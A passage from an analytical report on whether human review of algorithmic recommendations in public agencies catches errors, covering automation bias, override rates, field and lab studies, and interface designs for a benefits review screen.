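Coglianese and Lehr argue that courts should worry less about delegating power to algorithms than to private companies, because algorithms have no interests of their own. But the companies that supply algorithms do have interests, and a supplier may hide its product's weaknesses by claiming trade secrecy or make the product expensive to replace. An agency that has reorganised its work around the product will find it hard to refuse a price rise or an unwelcome change. American law may offer little protection. A federal court has already let the Federal Communications Commission rely on a private firm's measurements of radio markets, reasoning that the commission still made the decision.

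Building a tool in-house doesn't necessarily solve this. The Home Office developed its asylum summariser itself, but on an OpenAI model. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that both asylum tools use GPT-4o, and warns that they can filter the evidence because they write new text rather than only retrieving existing text. If OpenAI changed or withdrew the model, the department would have to test its tools again, largely on OpenAI's timetable. A legal opinion reported by EIN argues that the tools may breach duties of procedural fairness, data protection and equality, and the Home Office would have to answer such a challenge whoever built the model.

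Caputo proposes that government contracts include audit rights, access to data and the ability to switch suppliers, and that agencies keep enough expertise to evaluate what they buy. He suggests that governments may need to build public AI systems for core functions. Building the most capable language models would be expensive, but much useful advice can come from smaller models. The child protection tool used a form of logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. A university research centre built it from the records of the trial county and others in its state. An agency could own a model like that and employ a statistician who understands it.

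## Do officials check what the machine recommends?

Researchers can test arguments about human review by measuring how many of a system's mistakes officials catch and how many new ones they make. Officials may follow bad advice, often because of automation bias, or reject good advice. They may also follow advice mainly when it matches what they already believe, which researchers call selective adherence. Correcting one of these failures can make another worse. If the agency taught Tom Reid to distrust its classifier, he would approve fewer wrongful suspensions like Karen Holt's, but he would probably also let more fraud through.

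### What an override rate can tell an auditor

Suppose a system gives yes-or-no answers and is right in 95 per cent of cases. Over 10,000 cases it gives 9,500 right answers and 500 wrong ones, and an official reviews them all. With only two possible answers, every override either corrects a mistake or creates one. If the official catches a share $c$ of the wrong advice and overturns a share $o$ of the right advice, she removes $500c$ mistakes and adds $9{,}500o$. Review lowers the total only if

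$$500\,c > 9{,}500\,o \quad\text{or}\quad c > 19\,o$$

An official who overturns 3 per cent of the system's correct advice makes 285 new mistakes, so she must catch more than 285 of the system's 500 mistakes, or 57 per cent, to reduce the total. If she overturns more than about 5.3 per cent of the correct advice, she makes things worse even if she catches every mistake. A less accurate system is easier to improve. For a system that is right with probability $p$, the share of mistakes she must catch is more than $p/(1-p)$ times the share of correct advice she overturns. That multiplier is 19 at 95 per cent accuracy and 4 at 80 per cent.

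This arithmetic gives all mistakes equal weight, but some may do more harm than others. If the mistakes she catches do five times as much harm as the ones she makes, the share she catches needs to be only 3.8 times the share she overturns, or 11.4 per cent if she overturns 3 per cent.

An auditor can't tell whether officials pass this test just from how often they override the system. The three officials below each override it in 500 of the 10,000 cases.

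| How the official overrides | Wrong advice caught | Right advice overturned | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only when the system is wrong | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Correctly half the time | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| At random | 25 | 475 | 950 |

A fourth official who never overrides the machine leaves 500 mistakes, as many as the official who is correct half the time, but finishes much earlier.

An auditor who knows how accurate a system is can use a low override rate to work out the most mistakes that review could have corrected. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that, in early statistics, job centre clerks overrode the unemployment profiling algorithm in just under 1 case in 100. The clerks could therefore have corrected nearly every mistake if 99 per cent of the profiles were right, but at most one in twenty if 80 per cent were right.

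Other evidence makes the generous reading hard to believe. In an official evaluation, 44 per cent of the local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent said the system should change. The state audit office judged it ineffective and warned that it could lead to discrimination. So clerks were accepting nearly all the output of a system that many of their own offices thought poor. AlgorithmWatch attributes this to lack of time and fear of supervisors. In *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that research on oversight has concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected conditions like these. She groups them by whether they come from policy, the organisation, the profession or the technology.

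The recorded rate may also have missed some disagreement. Clerks entered applicants' answers into the algorithm by choosing from fixed lists, with 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work. A clerk who wanted a different profile could have chosen a different option, and the statistics would not have recorded an override.

### Following bad advice

Much of the early research on automation bias concerned aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms. Green, reviewing this work, cites Skitka and colleagues (1999), who distinguish two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. Reid made a commission error when he suspended Holt's payment. He would make an omission error if he ignored an obvious fraud because the classifier had scored it at 0.2. The same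 research suggests that automation may replace one set of errors with another without reducing the total.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge had already argued, in Green's summary, that automating parts of a job can make the remaining parts harder and cause the person's skills to deteriorate. A classifier that clears all the simple claims would leave Reid with the difficult ones and take away the routine practice that taught him what an ordinary claim looks like.

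Later experiments replaced the autopilot with predictive algorithms. In two papers from 2019, Green and Chen found that advice from an algorithm can make people's predictions more accurate, but that people usually choose badly when to depart from it. An agency may therefore benefit from giving officials the advice even if their overrides are poor. Police showed a similar weakness in a London trial of live facial recognition that Green cites, where officers judged three times as many of the computer's matches to be correct as actually were.

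Few studies measure both the benefit and the harm of advice in the same cases, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, does. Medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments with AI support, the advice moved their estimates across a 25 per cent threshold 67 times. It corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and led an expert to abandon a right answer in the other 38. On this measure, the experts were slightly less accurate after seeing the advice.

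The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent (38 of 560 assessments). That figure could falsely reassure an agency, because the 560 include all the assessments in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. When the AI was wrong, experts must have followed it more than 7 per cent of the time. Time pressure didn't change how often they did so, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. The sample was too small for more than descriptive statistics, so this result only hints at how seven minutes per file might affect Reid.

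### An accident in Allegheny County

The best evidence from a working office exists because of a software fault. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the hotline in Allegheny County, where call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, screeners have seen a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's predicted risk of being placed outside the home was 18 or more, the system labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

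The fault sometimes fed the model zeros in place of facts about a family's history, so the screeners saw some wrong scores, and nobody had told them about the fault. The researchers later worked out what each score should have been and compared it with what the screeners did. Their analysis covered 11,802 referrals and left out reports that the law required the county to investigate.

The screeners used the tool but didn't always follow it. They investigated about 45 per cent of referrals both before and after getting the tool, though they chose different ones. Among families whose correct score would have triggered the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent. But the screeners investigated only 66 per cent of the cases that carried the label, and 57 per cent of those that carried it by mistake.

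They did even better with families whose risk the tool had underestimated. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the underestimated cases and about 30 per cent of the rest. Their suspicions were often justified, since more than half of the underestimated families they investigated in that range then received services, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

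When the tool overstated a family's risk, the screeners clearly corrected it only at the top of the scale. Holt's score was also too high, so her case is less like the half of the study with the more encouraging results.

The 95 per cent example doesn't apply here, because a correctly calculated label can still lead to the wrong decision. The screeners refused 43 per cent of the mistaken mandatory labels and 34 per cent of all mandatory labels, which is far from a ratio of 19 to 1. But some refusals of correctly calculated labels could have been good decisions. A screener might, for example, rightly decline to investigate a high-scoring family because a colleague had visited the week before. The study shows that the screeners' decisions responded to errors they hadn't been told about, but not that their review lowered the total number of bad decisions.

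De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest reasons for the screeners' success but could not test them. The screeners still heard the call and could open the county's records, where the family's history was correct. They had learned the job before the tool existed, and the tool gave a score without reasons. An explanation might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to look at the records. Reid has the training, but his payslips take four minutes to open. A newer colleague would have neither the training nor quick access to the payslips.

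### Rejecting good advice

American judges, by contrast, have often not followed the machine's recommendations. Kentucky required its judges to consult risk assessments when setting bail, and in the following months the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to a study by the law professor Megan Stevenson reported in The Intercept (2020). But "judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said, and by the beginning of 2016 more than half of the increase had disappeared.

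An evaluation would have found that the tool had great influence in the first months but much less in 2016. Spatola described the opposite trend among chatbot users, who relied more on direct answers over time. One possible reason is that a judge who follows advice to release someone may be blamed in the newspaper if he does something wrong, but nobody will ever show her that a man she jailed would have come back to court. At Reid's agency, by contrast, agreeing with the system was the safe choice.

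Release rates alone can't show that the judges were wrong to change back, since they might have had information that the tool lacked. Angelova and colleagues found that nine in ten judges do worse than the algorithm when they override it, which makes that explanation less likely, but their study covered different judges.

Researchers ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, to test the effect of giving a judge scores and a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk tool. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, describes the setting as a first hearing at which a judge decides whether to release someone on a signature or demand cash. Preliminary results in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) showed little overall effect on the judge's decisions, though the tool seemed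 to make them more lenient for women whatever their risk and harsher for men it rated as risky. The analysis also suggested that the tool's recommendations might be needlessly severe. If so, a judge who ignored them did nothing wrong, and the trial is an example of sensible review.

*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, concludes that such tools have changed judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all. This finding weakens both the view that recommendations replace human judgment and the hope that the tools would greatly reduce the number of people in jail. But judges may not be typical of officials in general, because they have high status, work in public and can reject a recommendation without a supervisor's permission.

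Frontline officials also describe themselves as independent. In *From Satisficing to Artificing*, Thea Snow interviewed frontline staff who use algorithmic tools and found that most combined the advice with their own judgement. Ignoring the tool was the next most common response, and simple deference was rare. The interviews show how officials see themselves, but they are weaker evidence of what officials do than a record of decisions would be, because people who defer without noticing would not report it.

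### Following the advice that suits

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the largest experiment on discriminatory advice, from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more for picking good applicants.

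The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to three groups. One had no AI system. Another had a "fair" system, which ignored gender and nationality. The last had a "generic" system, which used both characteristics and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The warning didn't change how much people followed the advice. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very closely. Even when a system graded one applicant two points above the other, people chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by accepting every recommendation.

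Advice with so little influence can still do a lot of damage. Without an AI system, the professionals favoured women. With the fair system that preference disappeared, and with the generic system they discriminated against women. The generic system also led them to discriminate against Italians. Most of the professionals often disagreed with the machine, but a small push in the same direction on every choice was enough to reverse the pattern across the group.

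Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair system to suit their own preferences and followed the generic system more when it agreed with them. Their figures support a slightly different account, because people's stated preferences affected their choices by the same amount in all three groups. If people had used the advice selectively, their preferences should have mattered more when they had advice. It looks more as if they kept their existing biases and the system added its own.

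In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals discussed how they decided. They put their employer's interests above their own sense of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion whichever account of people's preferences is correct.

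Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), cited by Gaudeul and colleagues, tested selective adherence more directly. They showed people a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and attributed it either to an algorithm or to a human expert. People didn't defer to the algorithm more than to the expert. The researchers then varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference whether the prediction was attributed to the algorithm or the expert.

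When the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, this selective pattern did not appear. They suggest that the officials were wary because a recent scandal had revealed that Dutch authorities used an algorithm with discriminatory results to police childcare benefits. That may be right, but the civil servants could also have differed from the earlier participants in other ways, or guessed what the experiment was about. If the scandal did cause the difference, agencies should expect the effect to fade as people forget the scandal.

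*'Just like I thought'* (2023), by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, reports that frontline officials trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgement. An official who is usually right has some reason to trust advice that agrees with her, but agreement is good evidence only if the two judgements are independent. Holt's classifier learned from claims that earlier investigators had marked as fraudulent. If the same investigators trained Reid, he and the classifier could both treat irregular pay as a sign of fraud, and each would seem to confirm the other.

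In court, selective adherence can lead to unequal treatment even when the advice is even-handed. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), which found that the racial gap in jailing widened in Kentucky after judges began receiving risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the tool more, and judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. They also describe a Maryland study in which people, not software, had made mistakes in calculating recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount mistakenly high recommendations, but were more willing to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences. This resembles the experiment on teachers, where people were also selective about human advice.

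### When the adviser is a language model

Nearly all of these systems gave a score, a grade or a category, whereas a language model gives an argument. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) observes that a language model's advice comes with fluent explanations, which make it seem more credible, and that one model can advise on many different subjects. An official who learns that a particular score is unreliable for people with irregular pay can apply that lesson to later cases. She will find it harder to form such a rule for a model that both summarises medical reports and drafts refusal letters.

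The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias persists with newer AI tools and that its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Experiments with language models as advisers have begun in other fields, but neither of the two cited here tested officials with a caseload. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites a hiring experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI*, whose subtitle states that biased recommendations from language models alter human decisions. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) lists a preregistered randomised study of members of the public who used language models as medical assistants.

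The evidence for those comes mainly from interviews. Between June and August 2025, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 people who use or govern AI in British public services (*Fault Lines*, 2026). One described a social worker who asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment, then read the summary and found it had "called out something completely different". The participant said that if the social worker had not read it, the person she was assessing might not have received the right care plan.

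This single incident, told by someone other than the social worker, can't show how often such things happen. The researchers heard about it because she caught the mistake, and a social worker who missed it would have had nothing to report. Lyu and colleagues also report that councils rarely consider error rates or near misses when they measure what AI does for them.

The incident does show that a summary can be hard to check. The Allegheny screeners could notice a wrong score because the call and the records gave them separate information about the family. A summary may be all the reviewer sees of the file. The reviewer is often the social worker who wrote the assessment, and she can spot an invention by reading the summary alone. A manager who has never met the family would have to read the whole assessment to be sure nothing was invented, which uses up the time the summary was supposed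 to save. Omissions are even harder to catch, because a summary that leaves out the decisive fact can still read well.

Interviewees also said council staff were secretly using ChatGPT and pasting case notes into it. A council that doesn't know its staff received advice has no record of that advice, so it can't calculate an override rate or check whether the overrides were right.

### How far laboratory results carry over

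A common objection to the experiments is that the participants weren't officials and had nothing at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives this objection some support. Nine of the surveyed studies found automation bias and four didn't. Most of the nine used either online workers, on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, or experts on tasks unlike their usual work. The other four all used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Where experts did show bias on realistic tasks, the evidence for it was much weaker.

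The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the advice. Online workers earn more by finishing more tasks, so they hurry. This shouldn't reassure an agency much. Reid is an expert, but his incentives are close to an online worker's. He has sixty files to clear in a day, has to do extra paperwork whenever he disagrees, and seldom hears what happened to the claimants. Experiments on people in a hurry may predict his behaviour better than experiments on careful specialists.

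The type of task is a less reliable guide. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most research on automation bias concerned diagnosis, where somebody could already know the answer, while research on people's reluctance to use algorithms mostly concerned forecasts. But most of the studies in the 2025 survey that found bias involved forecasts. Public agencies ask for both diagnoses, such as whether Holt's wages doubled in October, and forecasts, such as whether a child will be safe next year. Holt's payslips would settle the first question, but no document could answer the second for a screener.

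The studies agree that officials seldom ignore a system completely and, outside places like Poland's job centres, seldom follow it completely. Its advice changes some of their decisions. On average, officials are not good at choosing when to depart from that advice, with Allegheny County the clearest exception. Screeners there had their own access to the facts and knew how to interpret them. Polish clerks could also override the algorithm, but they had little time and some reason to be afraid. Both offices would have met a rule that gives officials the right to override, despite these differences.

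None of the field studies shows how many mistakes review prevents overall, because measuring this requires real decisions in which somebody knows the advice was wrong. Researchers couldn't ethically give child protection staff false scores to see what happened. They can study old cases, in which nobody is at risk and staff may behave differently, or wait for a system to fail. De-Arteaga and colleagues remark that faults like Allegheny's are not unusual, but that the county was unusual in choosing to be open about it.

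## Can interface design make human review work?

Call screeners in Allegheny County caught some of their tool's mistakes because they could look up each family's records themselves. Tom Reid would have had the same advantage reviewing Karen Holt's claim if his screen had shown her payslips. Designers have proposed many other ways to make reviewers more careful, and researchers have tested several. Most of these designs change how often people accept a recommendation, but few make people better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

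### Why a reviewer might check

People who accept bad advice are often making a choice about effort, according to Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In a simple version of their argument, Reid checks a recommendation if

$$pV > k$$

where $p$ is the probability, as he sees it, that the recommendation is wrong, $V$ is what catching a mistake is worth to him, and $k$ is the cost of checking. Suppose he thinks one recommendation in ten is wrong. If opening the payslips takes four minutes, catching a mistake has to be worth 40 minutes of his time before he bothers. If the payslips are already on the screen and he can read them in 30 seconds, it has to be worth only five.

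Displaying the system's uncertainty raises $p$ in doubtful cases. A good explanation lowers $k$ by pointing Reid to the fact that matters. Requiring him to write a reason raises $V$, provided he expects somebody to read it. Mixing old claims with deliberately wrong recommendations into his ordinary work raises both $p$ and $V$, because he knows that some of the advice is wrong and that somebody will notice if he misses it.

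Some designs push the reviewer to think before accepting a recommendation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes how medicine and aviation use checklists and compulsory pauses to interrupt quick judgements, a method known as cognitive forcing. An interface for AI advice can do this by hiding the recommendation until the reviewer has given an answer, delaying it, or showing it only on request. Offering several options instead of one is a milder version, because the reviewer has to compare them. A second reviewer can also repeat the work in case the first was careless.

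### Deciding before the advice appears

The best-known test of cognitive forcing is by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each meal and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some people saw its advice and an explanation immediately, with or without its level of confidence. Others had to either answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to see it.

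| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped people resist bad advice, but on meals where the AI was wrong they still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages in the table imply that accuracy on meals where the AI was right fell from about 72 to 67 per cent, which cancelled most of the gain. A benefits agency might still accept that trade-off if wrongly stopping someone's payments does more harm than missing a fraud.

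The experiment offers mixed evidence that people dislike the designs that work, though researchers often cite it as proof. People rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who trusted the system less and were less keen to use it did better when the AI was wrong. But average trust and preference did not differ significantly between the forcing designs and the ordinary ones. An agency should probably still be wary of choosing a screen by staff vote, since reviewers may miss the most errors with the screen they find easiest to use.

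Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing would mainly help people who enjoy hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, those people got both choices right 11 per cent of the time with forcing, up from 2 per cent, while everyone else improved only from 3 to 6 per cent. But on the simpler job of spotting the right ingredient, which is closer to reading a payslip, both groups gained about equally.

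The three forcing designs performed about equally well, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first, but *Bias by Necessity* (2026) does. Participants saw a possibly misleading number either before or after some background information, then estimated a quantity. Their estimates moved about half the way from that number to the truth if they saw the number first, and about two-thirds of the way if they saw it later. This suggests that Reid should read the file before he sees 0.81.

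Having reviewers give their own answer before they see the AI's only partly protects them from its influence. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own estimates first, then moved roughly halfway towards the AI's. Explanations can increase this influence. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), people predicted sale prices alone and then again with an AI's prediction. Those who also saw a standard explanation, which shows how much each feature of the item contributed to the AI's prediction, tended to give final answers closer to the AI's.

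### Explanations that people can check

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested AI explanations on 731 people in five studies. People had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. For some, the screen also highlighted the AI's path, which ran through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. In small and medium mazes, the highlighting made no clear difference. In large mazes, which were hard to solve alone, it made people less likely to accept a wrong exit.

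Giving the same path in words ("left, up, right") did not reduce people's acceptance of wrong advice, because following it took nearly as much effort as solving the maze. Paying people 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer did reduce it, as the highlighting had. The effects of highlighting and payment both fit the inequality, since highlighting lowers $k$ and higher pay raises $V$.

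In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. This result has limited practical use, because software that can mark wrong advice must already be able to detect it, and could withhold the advice instead. If Holt's agency knew that its system misread four-weekly pay, it should change the income window rather than show Reid a warning.

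An explanation for Reid therefore has to help him find mistakes that nobody has anticipated. The explanation on his screen was that Holt's income had risen sharply, which was true by the system's measure but gave him nothing to check. If it had read "October income includes paydays on 2 and 30 October", with both payslips beside it, he would have seen the problem in seconds.

Research on language models has found similar results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large preregistered experiment in which explanations made people accept more of a model's answers, both right and wrong. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contained a contradiction they could notice. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, concludes that a reason should give the reader something to test. He also cites Chen and colleagues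 (2023), who found that explanations based on similar examples improved people's decisions, while lists of influential features did not. For Reid, a useful example would be an earlier claim officers had cleared because of four-weekly pay.

### Are people and AI better together?

A screen might help people without making their review worthwhile. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' $g$, which is roughly

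$$g \approx \frac{\text{average result together} - \text{average result of the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation of individual results}}$$

People working with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than the better of the two working alone ($g = -0.23$). That shortfall was slightly larger in decision tasks ($g = -0.27$). Neither explanations from the AI nor a display of its confidence made a significant difference.

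The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both ($g = 0.46$). Where the AI was better, adding people made its results worse ($g = -0.54$). Vaccaro and colleagues give an example in which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on two tasks. People classified 81 per cent of bird photographs correctly alone and 90 per cent with the AI. They detected fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. Reid is like the people classifying birds when he has Holt's payslips in front of him, and closer to the people judging hotel reviews when he doesn't.

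Later work has qualified this result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall loss or gain. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same research and found that most of the studies had done nothing to help participants learn, such as telling them whether they had been right. It found tentative evidence that people and AI did better together in the studies that gave this feedback.

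*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) used AI agents to gather 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. The pattern was similar: people working with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone ($g = -0.35$). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. Giving people and AI different parts of a task was associated with better results on both measures. These last findings are exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. The analysis left out simple classifiers like the one that scored Holt, so the 2024 results are a better guide to those.

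Other recent experiments show how a designer could mistake greater agreement with an AI for better judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people saw advice from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. The advice was shown plain, broken down by the type of data behind it, with explanations, or with all of these. People accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice in 61.8 per cent of cases with the plainest display and 66.9 per cent with the richest, but only because they agreed with the AI more often. Accepting all the advice would have scored 75 per cent. Across all the displays, people overrode 39 per cent of the wrong advice and 28 per cent of the right advice. For yes-or-no advice of that accuracy, review reduces mistakes only if people override wrong advice at more than three times the rate at which they override right advice.

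Warnings tend instead to make people rely less on AI advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a 400-person trial of a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each made people less likely to follow wrong advice in at least some conditions, but people generally did not get better at telling good advice from bad. Some grew more confident after choosing badly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such designs, also finds that several had no effect or made matters worse.

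Displayed uncertainty is also little help in Holt's case, because the system was confident in its error. It gave her 0.81 because it misread her four-weekly pay, and it would be just as confident about everyone else paid on that schedule.

### Planted errors, second reviewers and written reasons

An agency can measure which officers are paying attention by giving them old claims with planted errors in the recommendations. Airport security uses a similar method, inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The agency must also include some old claims with correct recommendations, because otherwise an officer who rejected everything would pass.

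Even ten planted errors distinguish good reviewers from bad ones fairly well. If the pass mark is seven, an officer who catches 90 per cent of errors passes 99 times out of 100. One who catches half passes 17 times, and one who catches 30 per cent passes once. But the test covers only the kinds of error planted in it. If every planted claim involves someone with monthly pay, Reid could pass and still suspend Holt. He might also learn to recognise the planted claims by their old dates and check only those carefully.

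Second reviewers, such as appeal officers, help most when their mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's. If neither officer can see a claimant's payslips, they will probably miss the same errors, and the agency will have paid for a second review that didn't catch them. A second officer who can see the first one's decision may simply agree with it.

Whether offering several options helps a reviewer depends on who writes them. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend showing a range instead of a single figure. But if the options were to suspend Holt today, on Friday or next week, Reid would make the same mistake by choosing any of them.

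Some indirect evidence supports requiring written reasons. *Computer Says No* (2021) reports that people who feel accountable examine decisions more thoroughly and take in more information. But a text box may not make Reid feel accountable, and he could paste "evidence reviewed, decision appropriate" into it sixty times a day. Lumbroso proposes that people record what would have changed their decision. Reid would have to write something like "I would pay if the payslips explained the rise", which might well prompt him to look at the payslips. Lumbroso illustrates the idea mostly with his own software projects and has not tested it on officials.

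### What a screen cannot supply

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) describe four workshops where they asked 12 students and researchers with grading experience to design their own oversight screens. Each participant had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Most began by regrading everything, then found they couldn't finish and that the AI had saved them no work.

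Two of the four groups drew their ideal screens without an accept or reject button for individual answers, because they wanted to stop themselves from regrading. They preferred to look for unusual answers and for students whom the AI had narrowly failed. That is a sensible way to oversee grades, but it would not suit suspensions if each claimant is entitled to a person's judgement. The managers who write Reid's job description have to settle whether he is deciding claims or looking for faults in the system, because a new screen will not make that clear to him.

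*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* reports a three-month study of eight university tutors who reviewed students' conversations with an AI learning assistant. After two months, the researchers added several features, including filters for choosing conversations and a page for sharing odd cases with other tutors. The tutors liked these two features but still doubted that their comments made any difference, and the researchers had used those comments to change the assistant only once. The researchers concluded that the problem lay in the oversight arrangement and that a better interface could not fix it.

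Darapaneni and colleagues argue that oversight is first a problem of organisational design, and then of interface design. They want reviewers to train on cases where the system is known to be wrong, have time to deliberate, and be able to override the system without harming their careers. They also want agencies to examine cases where reviewers agree with the system as well as those where they disagree. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a multidisciplinary research seminar, treats interfaces as one technical factor in oversight and warns that human oversight cannot deal with every risk. In the Polish job centres, the software let clerks override it, but their managers did not always allow them to.

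### A review screen for Holt's claim

Suppose Reid's agency rebuilt his screen and his working day together. A flagged claim would go through these steps:

1. The software selects the claim and puts the payslips, a calendar of paydays and six months of income on one screen. It shows no score or recommendation.
2. Reid chooses to pay, telephone or suspend, and names the document he relied on.
3. The recommendation appears, with the facts behind it and links to the evidence.
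4. Reid keeps or changes his answer. Every choice takes the same number of clicks and one sentence on what would have changed his mind. The agency keeps both answers.
5. If his final answer differs from the recommendation, or if he switched to suspending after seeing it, a second officer decides from the documents alone. The claimant is paid in the meantime, and Reid needs nobody's permission to disagree.
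6. Each week he also gets two closed claims with known outcomes, one with a right recommendation and one with a wrong one. Each month he learns how he did on them and what happened to his real cases.

Holt's two October payslips are 28 days apart, so Reid chooses to pay. The system recommends suspension, but a second officer looks at the payslips and also chooses to pay, so Holt never gets a letter.

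| Feature | Evidence for it | What is still hope |
|---|---|---|
| Payslips on the same screen | Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when checking was easy | That results from mazes apply to benefit claims |
| Deciding first | Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing designs helped people resist wrong advice | That total accuracy improves, and that officers keep thinking after the first month |
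| Equal effort for every choice | In an experiment with 2,784 people described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people corrected fewer AI errors when correcting took extra effort | That managers don't penalise disagreement in other ways |
| Monthly results | Studies that gave people feedback showed tentatively better joint results | That the agency learns the right answer often enough |
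| Sentence on what would change the decision | Indirect, from research on accountability | That officers don't paste the same sentence every time |
| Second officer | Two officers miss fewer errors than one if their mistakes are unrelated | That they are unrelated |
| Planted claims | They measure whether officers catch known errors | That they also make officers more careful |

The first feature is probably the best value because it makes checking much quicker. Adding a second officer is expensive. If a quarter of files need a second review of the same length, an officer can complete only 48 files a day instead of 60, so the agency would have to hire more staff or flag fewer people.

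### Buttons and attention

Even if a legislator required every feature in the table, officers could comply without thinking. An inspector can confirm from a screenshot that a button for refusing exists and from a log that Reid pressed it, but has no similar way to confirm that he paid attention. If the law required at least three minutes per file, Reid could leave each file open while he answered his email.

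The button is also much cheaper, because the agency pays for it once but pays for officers' attention every day in salaries. A rule that gave officers 15 minutes for each file would cut Reid's day from sixty files to 28. The agency would then need more than twice as many officers, an expense that legislators don't have to fund if they vote for the button instead.

The law could come closer to ensuring that reviewers pay attention by regulating results, with a test of whether they catch deliberately planted errors. The agency would then have a reason to provide time and training, since it could not pass without them. But someone outside the agency would have to choose the errors, because an agency that set its own test could plant only obvious ones.

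## Can officials explain and answer for decisions a machine recommended?

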